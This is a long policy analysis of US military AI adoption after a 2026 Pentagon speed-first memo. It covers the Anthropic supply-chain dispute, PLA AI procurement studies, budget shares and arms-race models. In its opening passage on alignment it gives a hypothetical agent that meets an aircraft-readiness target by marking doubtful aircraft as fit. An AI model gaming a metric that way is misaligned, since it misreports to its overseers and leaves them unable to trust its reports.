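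Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI developers use the word to mean making a model follow human values and intentions, and a federal court described Anthropic's training methods in those terms in 2026. A misaligned model might still be competent. For example, if an air force told an agent to raise the share of aircraft ready to fly, the agent could meet the target by marking doubtful aircraft as fit, without making any more of them ready.

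In government, alignment often means agreement between offices and policies. Hegseth used the verb "align" this way twice in the same memo, when he described his order as "aligned with" the president's AI plan and told the CDAO to make sure older AI guidance "aligns with" the new directives. On this reading, he was giving officials ordinary management advice not to wait until every office agreed.

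A third possible meaning of "alignment" is political. Hegseth objected to models with ideological "tuning", so he might have seen a developer's idea of good alignment as a fault. But he made that complaint elsewhere in the memo and wanted to keep such models out, whereas he was willing to tolerate imperfect alignment. The technical meaning seems the most natural in a document about AI, and only that meaning makes the sentence important, though the bureaucratic meaning fits the surrounding lines about cycle times fairly well.

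In June, the president set a standard that is hard to reconcile with the technical meaning. In NSPM-11, the White House required AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what developers call alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The two orders are compatible if it is acceptable to use imperfectly steerable systems whose mistakes people can catch and reverse. Catching and reversing mistakes is easier when a system forecasts pump failures than when it plans an attack.

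### The sentence as an inequality

Hegseth's claim is a comparison of expected losses. Let *g* be the amount by which early fielding cuts the chance of losing a war, and *W* the loss if the war is lost. Let *h* be the amount by which it raises the chance of a serious accident, and *H* the harm the accident does. Speed is the better choice when

*g* × *W* > *h* × *H*

In this purely illustrative example, losing the war does 1,000 units of harm and an accident does 100. Early fielding lowers the chance of defeat by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of an accident by 2 points. If the rival also fields early, the chance of defeat falls by only 0.1 point.

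| Case | Gain from speed | Cost of speed | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rival does not respond | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Speed |
| The rival matches the move | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Caution |

Speed breaks even when the gain is 0.2 points, so caution wins only if the rival wipes out more than four-fifths of the advantage. If a planner does not know whether the rival will respond, speed remains the better bet until the chance of a matching move exceeds about 89%. Hegseth's sentence is fairly robust on these numbers, but much less so if the accident is worse. With a harm of 500 instead of 100, the expected loss from speed rises to 10, and speed only breaks even if the rival does nothing.

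The figures in the second row also depend on American haste causing the rival's haste. If China will field its systems early in any case, moving slowly would leave the United States facing a faster opponent with slower tools, and the gain from keeping up could again be the full point. An official who expects this can favour speed even knowing that China will have the same technology. But a rival who hurries will have accidents too. If those added another 2 points of risk and harmed both sides equally, for instance through a false alarm in a crisis, the added risk in the second row would double to 4 points.

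Planners often decide whether to test a tool for another two weeks, but rarely whether to field it at all. Suppose the gain of 10 comes from having a tool two years early and builds up evenly over that time. A two-week delay then gives up one fifty-second of the gain, or about 0.19. If the extra testing removed a tenth of the accident risk, it would save 0.2, so even a modest improvement in safety would justify the wait. Hegseth could therefore be right that speed generally matters more than caution and still be wrong about many particular tests.

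### Which checks still apply

The main check on weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires two rounds of senior approval. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The 2023 rewrite grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to help programmes through the process. It added no major new limits, as Breaking Defense reported at the time.

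Clearer rules can speed up adoption. A former official whose office handled the rewrite recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed the original directive banned autonomous weapons. It did not, but they were holding back because they thought it did.

The president's June order to update the directive also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. CSIS argues for treating the software behind a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 text, much of Agent Network probably escapes the weapons review because it is decision-support software. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The 2023 version remains in force until the secretary replaces it.

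In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its 2023 strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI also promised speed, but treated good data and responsible use as the foundation for it. In his memo, Hegseth neither mentions nor cancels these documents, but he orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new orders, so officials can hardly use the older documents to resist them.

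Statutes are harder to remove. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers, discusses the memo alongside the 2026 defence authorisation act, whose AI provisions are binding. One of them requires a team from across the department to develop a common way of assessing AI models. The Senate and House have also drafted competing AI provisions for the 2027 act, but these drafts are not binding.

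| Check | Position after the January memo | Could the Barrier Removal Board waive it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | The 2023 version applies until the secretary issues an update | Possibly, because it is policy and not a statute |
| 2020 ethical principles | Not withdrawn, and the directive applies them to weapons | Possibly, for the same reason |
| 2023 adoption strategy | Not withdrawn, but subordinate to the new orders | It sets goals, so there is little to waive |
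| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | In force | No |
| NSPM-11 | In force since June 2026 | No, because a Pentagon board cannot overrule the president |

It is unclear whether the board can waive the directive's requirements. The memo does not exempt weapons reviews from the board's power, although the directive has its own procedure for urgent waivers. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a bill in June that would settle the matter. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into the permanent law on the armed forces, so that no Pentagon board could waive them.

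The Pentagon also needs staff to carry out its testing rules. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of new equipment under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The office, which exists by statute, kept its duties. Seven months later, he told the department to take on new AI models every time a company released one. Unless the services do more of the testing themselves, the office will have more to test with fewer people.

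The June order adds some caution. It gave officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI in national security, called for an AI test range and made commanders accountable for lawful use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, since it replaced a Biden-era memorandum. That is a fair description of priorities, but if officials produce usable testing standards, they will have something the January memo lacked.

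### The dispute with Anthropic

One supplier, Anthropic, soon refused to sign the "any lawful use" clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

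According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute grew in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction before Claude could join GenAI.mil. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. These two restrictions were only promises in a contract, because Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model.

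Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This warning, from the company that had trained and tested the model, concerned the risk that Hegseth's memo accepted. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

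At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's designation followed. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days. The order also covered contractors, as General Atomics told its suppliers in April in its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026). On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, almost a month before the department's deadline, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

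The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August, the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. The judge noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

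On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different statute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had described one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version rather than the one built for national security work.

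The appeals court left it to the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

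The Pentagon's argument is serious because a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation, and voters cannot remove a company's executives if they make bad decisions about war. Even the California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The president's June order went further and required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

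But if the company that built a model refuses to support a certain use and warns against it, a buyer who wants to avoid accidents should at least check whether the warning is right. The Pentagon can do that checking itself, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier if it preferred one. The dispute also shows that officials ranked the right to use models as they saw fit above another of the memo's aims, getting the best models into use within 30 days. Hegseth gave up a model whose capabilities he had praised in order to secure that right.

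### New suppliers for classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with other AI companies to work on its classified networks. The website Live in the Future lists eight companies with such agreements: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI, SpaceX and Oracle. Five months earlier, Claude had been the only AI model on those networks. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Reflection AI had not yet announced a commercial product.

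Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one of them fails, raises its prices or objects to a mission, but it also means more testing. If five of the companies each released a new model every three months, testers would face 20 new models a year, each with a 30-day deadline. Some of that work would overlap. But a general test would not be enough, because a model that handles intelligence reports well can still give bad advice on targets.

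### What the projects had shown by late 2026

GenAI.mil has the clearest results. The CDAO reports one million users, about a third of the workforce, and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user. Staff also used the platform to build 100,000 agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). These numbers show that people are trying the tools, but the agent count doesn't separate agents that were built once and forgotten from those that whole offices rely on.

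Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as describing a report to Congress that was drafted in five hours instead of 200. If that is typical, it is a real gain, and an error in a draft does little harm if someone reads it before it goes out. The saving depends on how much of the five hours goes into checking.

The 30-day rule seems to have been harder to meet. GenAI.mil started with only Google's Gemini, and in May a CDAO official said that more models would arrive within a few months, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Air Force's Personnel Center (2026) reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok on 1 September, although both had been public for years. The rule concerns new versions, so the delay does not prove a breach, but contracts and security approvals evidently take longer than 30 days.

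Among the combat projects, Swarm Forge has the most specific result. The CDAO says it worked with US Special Operations Command to take new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. In June it picked 25 companies, including Anduril and AeroVironment, for the project's second event (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Agent Network is at an earlier stage. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced its launch with several regional commands in June, and the project's first phase is to build a framework for the agents.

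The Pentagon can point to quick deliveries within a year of the memo. But none of these figures measures how often the tools were wrong or whether they helped anyone fight better, and both measurements would be needed to quantify Hegseth's inequality.

### A British comparison

The UK Ministry of Defence also wants to move quickly. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. But its standing rules on AI, issued in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, require senior officers to take responsibility for the ethical use of AI in their organisations and require more senior approval for riskier projects.

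A British team therefore has to work out how much harm a tool could do before it knows how quickly it can proceed. An American team starts with an instruction that delay is the greater danger, so anyone who wants to slow down has to make the case for it. The two approaches may well lead to the same decision about office software. They are more likely to lead to different decisions about a tool that recommends targets, where the potential harm is large and hard to estimate and the American team may not need a weapons review.

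## Procurement and budget data: what rivals are building and whether it is an arms race

American officials tell Congress that China is arming quickly, and much of the case for moving quickly depends on that claim. Outsiders can check part of it because China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise many of their purchases online so that companies can bid. CSET researchers have published three large studies of these notices since 2021. The notices provide a lot of information about what the PLA wants, less about what it spends and very little about what its soldiers use.

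### Chinese contracts in 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) draws on 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies issued between March and December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts, for goods ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, because "learning" also matched military education and "robot" matched ordinary factory machinery. The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public contracts.

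Intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, accounted for 35% of the 343 contracts. Another 18% concerned intelligence and surveillance, 11% maintenance and logistics, and 8% electronic warfare and information operations. The maintenance contracts paid for software to diagnose faults and predict orders for supplies, which would be familiar to a US Air Force supply officer. Among the notices that gave a price, the average was $240,000 and the highest was $3 million, so the largest programmes are probably secret.

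From this sample, the researchers estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and equipment had taken about 41% of the budget in 2017, the last year with published details, which implies roughly $86 billion for equipment. The researchers multiplied that amount by 1.9%, the share of contracts in the sample that concerned AI. Because this is a share of the number of contracts, not their value, the estimate is too high for purchases of this kind if a typical AI contract is smaller than a typical equipment contract. It may also be too low, since about 5% of the armed services' own public contracts concerned AI, and 5% of $86 billion is $4.3 billion. Fedasiuk and colleagues called their figure a floor because it excludes research money and secret programmes.

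CSET described Chinese military investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", but the comparison depends on which American figure is used. Analyses of the 2020 Pentagon budget found $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. CSET's range for China, $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, included autonomous vehicles, so the fairer comparison is with the combined American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On those numbers, China could have been spending anywhere from a third as much as the United States to slightly more.

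### Chinese contracts and requests in 2023 and 2024

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. They classified each notice with both keyword lists and a small OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the results differed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" included virtual reality, data labelling and smart manufacturing.

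State-owned companies won the most valuable contracts, averaging about $747,000 each. One of them, the military electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that declared no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. The 243 companies together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes, although their contracts averaged only about $170,000. Some may have undeclared state ties.

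Purchases grew but did not surge. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, apparently because they divided by the later figure.) The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%, to $183 million. The researchers compared only these months because part of the data for early 2023 is missing.

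The 2,090 contracts with a published price came to only $535.5 million over two years. If the others cost the same on average, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year, which is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion that the earlier study called a floor. One study added up published contract prices and the other extrapolated to a whole budget, so the gap is not evidence that the PLA cut its AI spending by three-quarters. It does show how little anyone outside China knows about that spending.

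The companion study covers what the PLA asked for. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. A language model translated them, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals as they went. They found requests for:

- software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
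- forecasts of political crises, drawn from news and social media
- sensors to find American ships on the surface and submarines beneath it
- tools to interfere with satellite signals
- systems for making deepfakes and for detecting them
- robotic dogs for surveillance

Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks at once. Their claim that the PLA emphasises finding American ships is therefore an impression from wide reading. Other researchers would struggle to check it, since the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

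Many of the PLA requests gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Hegseth similarly gave his Pace-Setting Projects six months for a first demonstration. Many of the PLA requests also excluded companies that had been in business for less than three years. None was for a major weapon, and the small budgets suggest that the PLA was trying many ideas and expected some to fail.

This evidence only partly supports the second step in the case for speed, that rivals are adopting military AI fast. The PLA is certainly trying to buy AI quickly, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to working products, let alone which products reached ordinary units. The Pentagon's own unfinished experiments would make just as long a list. Some later evidence comes closer to showing actual use. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports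 that in 2025 Chinese units were buying tools built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and that some had begun pilots. It also found private firms ahead of state-owned ones among the suppliers.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives the army modern vehicles, and informatisation connects forces through networks and data. The PLA aims to complete both by 2027. The third stage, intelligentisation, adds AI to command, logistics and the process of finding and striking targets. Progress is uneven, and Fedasiuk and colleagues quote an analyst who noted that some units were still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones.

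The PLA expects AI to serve a theory of victory it calls system destruction warfare. The aim is to paralyse an opponent by hitting its command posts, sensors and communications, without having to destroy every tank. AI would help find the weak points. American forces have reason to take the idea seriously because they depend heavily on networks.

The Pentagon's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, says China expects the next military revolution when forces "transition to 'intelligentized' warfare", as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. This matches the PLA's own doctrine. A 2020 Chinese military textbook called intelligentisation a "new military revolution", according to ISW's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The Pentagon also judged that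 Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

### Russia's drones

Before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia had a widely reported goal of making about 30% of its military equipment robotic by 2025 or 2030, depending on the account. The war pushed it towards cheaper systems. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) writes that Russia now mass-produces drones, but that corruption and rigid institutions hold it back and it lags in chips, data centres and AI models. Roughly a million people, many of them technically skilled, left Russia within months of the invasion. Ferguson is a technology investor with stakes in many AI companies, and he gives no production figures for Russia.

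Russia and Ukraine are building drones faster in response to each other. But they are at war, and a definition of "arms race" that included every war would not help a planner who wants to avoid an arms race.

### Reaction or parallel modernisation

The PLA, like the US Air Force, would want some of its software, such as predictive maintenance tools, even without a rival. Only purchases that respond to American programmes support the arms-race objection.

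The clearest Chinese reaction in these studies concerns drone swarms. Fedasiuk and colleagues found several lines of Chinese research into jamming two American swarm projects, LOCUST and Gremlins. Because this research targets specific American projects, it is a response to them, and the PLA might have spent the money elsewhere if they had not existed.

The PLA's interest in using AI to find American ships and submarines is also a reaction, but mostly to the American fleet rather than to American AI. The US Navy had these vessels long before it had machine learning, and China would want to find them even if the Pentagon had no AI programme. Much of the PLA's demand for AI seems to respond to American strength in general, so a pause in American AI projects would probably do little to reduce it.

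Timing is weaker evidence. In 2014 the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use robotics and AI to make up for growing Chinese and Russian strength. China's defence white paper first mentioned intelligentisation the next year. Project Maven, from which the Maven Smart System grew, followed in 2017, and by 2020 Xi Jinping had made intelligentisation a major priority. This order is equally consistent with China responding to American plans and with both militaries noticing the same advances in commercial AI at about the same time. It can still rule out some causes. ISW points out that Xi's priority came before the full-scale war in Ukraine, so neither the war nor any later American programme created it.

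Imitation also makes it harder to tell whether this is an arms race. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, the PLA regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for developing AI. Probasco and colleagues cite Maven, along with Israeli and Ukrainian systems, as examples of the decision-support software that China is also pursuing. A Chinese officer who asks for something like Maven may feel threatened by it, or may simply think it is a good idea. American restraint would do more to change his mind if he felt threatened.

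American officials say openly that they are reacting to China. The Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones as a counter to China, then dissolved it in late 2025 and moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to PureSource News. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists "China's unprecedented military buildup" among the dangers the budget should address. Replicator is better evidence of a reaction than a line in a budget request, because its design responds to China's forces. Large numbers of cheap drones make sense against an enemy with more ships and missiles near Taiwan than the United States can easily match.

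Analysts can also prompt one country to react to another's purchasing. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond to China's short deadlines by speeding up its own purchasing. They also recommend adopting AI responsibly and holding talks with Beijing. But if the Pentagon followed only the first recommendation, a Chinese analyst reading American procurement notices could recommend that China speed up too.

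Rivals also react to each other over chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Reuters (2025) found purchasing notices and patents in which organisations linked to the PLA sought or used chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and quoted an analyst who saw a shift towards suppliers with only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the shift, which would also fit Beijing's campaign for home-made technology. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) draws on PLA notices to argue for limits on chip sales. Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA still wants American designs.

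### Chinese doubts about reliability

Some Chinese officers worry about the same failures as American testers do. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that PLA officers expressed "serious reservations" about lethal autonomous weapons, although military laboratories continued research into target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use. CSET also describes a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which defence experts wrote that technical obstacles could limit China's gains from military AI.

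The PLA has little recent combat experience, because China last fought a war in 1979. Fedasiuk and colleagues link this to a shortage of certain data, such as the radar signatures that a weapon needs to recognise a target. An American planner can take some comfort from that, but a force that trains its software on poor data may find out only in a crisis that the software is wrong.

But Chinese leaders also doubt the judgement of their own officers, and Probasco and colleagues think this makes decision-support software especially attractive to them. If the PLA buys software to correct officers' decisions, it is unlikely to rely on those officers to catch the software's mistakes, which weakens the usual safeguard. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such software could cause miscalculation, and suggest that Washington discuss it with Beijing even though a binding agreement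 is unlikely.

### How much of the US budget is AI?

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own section in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported that the section totalled $13.4 billion, a little over 1.3% of a plan of nearly $1 trillion. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the same request included $3.4 billion for one crewed fighter programme, the F-47, about a quarter of the amount for all autonomous systems.

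Even the 1.3% depends partly on labelling. Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. A person on the ground may fly a remotely operated aircraft by hand, with little or no AI on board. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money by searching budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated", much as CSET's researchers had searched Chinese contracts. Those search terms would exclude a program that drafts intelligence reports, even though it is plainly AI.

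The request for fiscal 2027 was much larger. MeriTalk reported $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of $75 billion for drones and defences against them, of which $54.6 billion was for DAWG. The office's budget was $225.9 million the year before, so the request would increase it about 240-fold.

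Dividing by the full request of $1.5 trillion gives the share that goes to AI. The answer depends on what one puts on top of the fraction:

| What counts as AI spending in fiscal 2027 | Amount | Share of $1.5 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven and its companion battle-management platform | $2.3 billion | 0.15% |
| AI and joint command and control, without the "arsenal" | $12.5 billion | 0.8% |
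| AI and joint command and control, with the "arsenal" | $58.5 billion | 3.9% |
| The line above, plus drones and counter-drone systems | $133.5 billion | 8.9% |

The broadest definition gives a share nearly 60 times the narrowest. All the definitions are defensible, but the first row leaves out most of what the Pentagon would call AI, while the last includes nets and guns for shooting down drones and may count some items twice. A writer who wants to show a race can therefore quote 8.9% and a sceptic 0.8%, both correctly calculated.

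If the Pentagon spread the $46 billion evenly over five years, the third row would fall to $21.7 billion for 2027, or 1.4%. Only about $1 billion of DAWG's money is in the regular budget, according to PureSource News. The other $53 billion depends on a separate budget bill, and the group would have up to five years to commit it. If Congress did not pass that bill, DAWG's budget would still more than quadruple, though that is far less than a 240-fold increase.

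Comparisons with China are even less reliable. The $58.5 billion US request is about 37 times CSET's $1.6 billion floor for China, but the request is for 2027 and includes command networks, while CSET's figure is an estimate for about 2020 based on a 1.9% share of public contracts. China's published budget also omits several kinds of military spending, its most expensive AI projects are probably secret, and a yuan buys more engineering there than the exchange rate suggests. Neither figure includes spending by civilian companies, which have paid for much of the research in both countries.

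### Copying as a limit on any lead

The Department of the Air Force expects rivals to copy advances in computing quickly, and they can copy an AI model using only its answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, explains this method, called distillation. An engineer sends a very large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers, including any reasoning it shows. The engineer then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student can come close to the teacher's performance at a small fraction of the cost, without anyone stealing the teacher's code.

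Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which distillation cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. This comparison understates the cost of copying, because the Stanford team started from a model Meta had already trained. Elbaum also points to the Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026, and calls distillation a major driver of this change. Chinese companies also have good engineers and ideas of their own, and the leaderboard does not measure how much each of these factors contributed.

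Suppose a new American model gives one unit of advantage for every month in which China has no equal, and copying it takes six months. If the Pentagon fields the model after one month, it gains five units, and another month of testing would reduce that to four. If copying took two years, the extra month would reduce the gain from 23 units to 22. Faster copying therefore reduces the total gain but not the amount lost by testing for another month, so a planner should accept less risk to obtain that gain.

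Copying also lets China benefit directly from faster American development. When an American company releases a better model to the public, Chinese engineers can use it to improve their own, whether or not anyone in Beijing has decided to respond to the Pentagon. Elbaum proposes delaying some public releases so that the Pentagon can use the new models first. The 30-day clock in Hegseth's memo starts on the day of public release, so early access would also give testers more time if the Pentagon used it for testing.

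Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers, but it does not transfer sensor data that the Air Force never put into a public model, or a squadron's skill in using its software. Elbaum concedes that access to a leading model is only a first requirement, since the forces still have to integrate and test it. If models become easy to match, the remaining advantage will come from private data and adoption, which are much harder to copy by querying a model.

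### Applying the definition

Wallace's test requires growth in total military spending, so it does not depend on a definition of AI. The test has four parts, and the evidence on them is mixed.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The states are of roughly comparable strength | The United States outspends China several times over, but Chinese AI is close behind and China makes far more drones | Arguably |
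| Their defence policies depend heavily on each other | US budgets cite China, and the PLA plans against the United States as its "strong enemy" | Yes |
| Both raise spending abnormally fast at the same time | China's announced budget has grown by just under 6% a year since 2013, while the United States has requested 44% more for 2027 | Not yet |
| Rivalry, and not domestic politics, drives the growth | Some programmes have a clear link to the rival, but many do not | Unclear |

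China's announced budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year in charge, according to the Pentagon report cited by Deseret News (2026). Doubling in 12 years means growth of about 6% a year, which is a little above Wallace's historical norm of 4 to 5% and well short of the 10% he associated with arms races. The true rate could be higher because the announced budget omits some spending, but that spending would have to grow much faster than the rest for total growth to reach 10%.

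The American request would easily pass Wallace's threshold. The U.S. government describes it as a rise of 44%, and Janes reports that the Department of the Air Force would get $391.1 billion, an increase of 33.6%. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* puts the base budget at $1.15 trillion without the $350 billion that depends on the separate bill, which would still be an increase of roughly 10 to 15%. But one large request does not establish an arms race, because the test requires sustained American growth and a matching Chinese acceleration. China's 2028 and 2029 budgets will be better evidence of whether that is happening than anything available in 2026.

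The same thresholds mislead when applied to AI spending alone, because spending on new technologies grows quickly from almost nothing. DAWG's budget would count as the fastest arms race in history, but a new office's first purchases of ordinary equipment would also qualify. The 12.5% rise in the value of PLA contracts also exceeds Wallace's 10%, but it covers eight months of 2023 and 2024 and excludes secret contracts.

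The fourth condition is the hardest to settle because the wars in Ukraine and Iran gave the Pentagon strong reasons to buy drones. Ferguson blames American failures in Iran partly on a shortage of them. Even without the PLA to consider, the Pentagon might have asked for billions of dollars' worth of drones after those wars, though probably not quite as many.

### The dispute over the term

Scharre's phrase "adoption competition" suits most of this evidence. Both countries are trying out many small systems on short deadlines, often from commercial suppliers, and AI takes up a modest share of their budgets under all but the broadest definitions. Heather Roff, a political theorist, also objected to the arms race label in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that calling the rivalry an arms race could itself worsen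 it. Her first point applies well to fault diagnosis and translation software, but rather badly to drone swarms and research on jamming them.

The "arms race" label can also stop people from asking whether there is a race, because officials ordered to win one will find the question awkward. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth's memo treats the race as a settled fact, although nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. During the Cold War, American fears of a bomber gap and then a missile gap similarly went beyond the evidence.

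Others readily use the term "arms race". The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* takes the race for granted in its title and discusses concerns about how it is going. Ferguson, who has the most developed argument, thinks power will depend on making drones in quantity, having good AI, having data to train it on, and putting all of this into use despite resistance from established interests. He expects superpowers to invest on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes, and doubts that arms control can work, because a state can easily hide software from inspectors. He discloses that his investments would gain from the spending he recommends, though this does not make him wrong.

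Ferguson and Scharre disagree less than their terms suggest. Ferguson considers the ability to put AI into use, which Scharre calls adoption, perhaps the most important of his four factors. They differ on whether the contest is large and dangerous enough to be called an arms race. Ferguson shows convincingly that the United States is behind in drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to acquire 300,000 by 2027, while he expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million in 2026 alone. But he traces much of China's lead to high-volume commercial markets, which Chinese factories would have served even if the Pentagon had never bought a drone.

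## Formal models: when competitors race and when they hold back

Mathematical models show that the course of an arms race depends heavily on how strongly the competitors react to each other's programmes, though neither the models nor procurement records reveal how strongly the United States and China do so. The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War.

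### Richardson's equations

Suppose two rival states have arms of amounts *x* and *y*. Richardson described how fast each amount changes:

*dx*/*dt* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

*dy*/*dt* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

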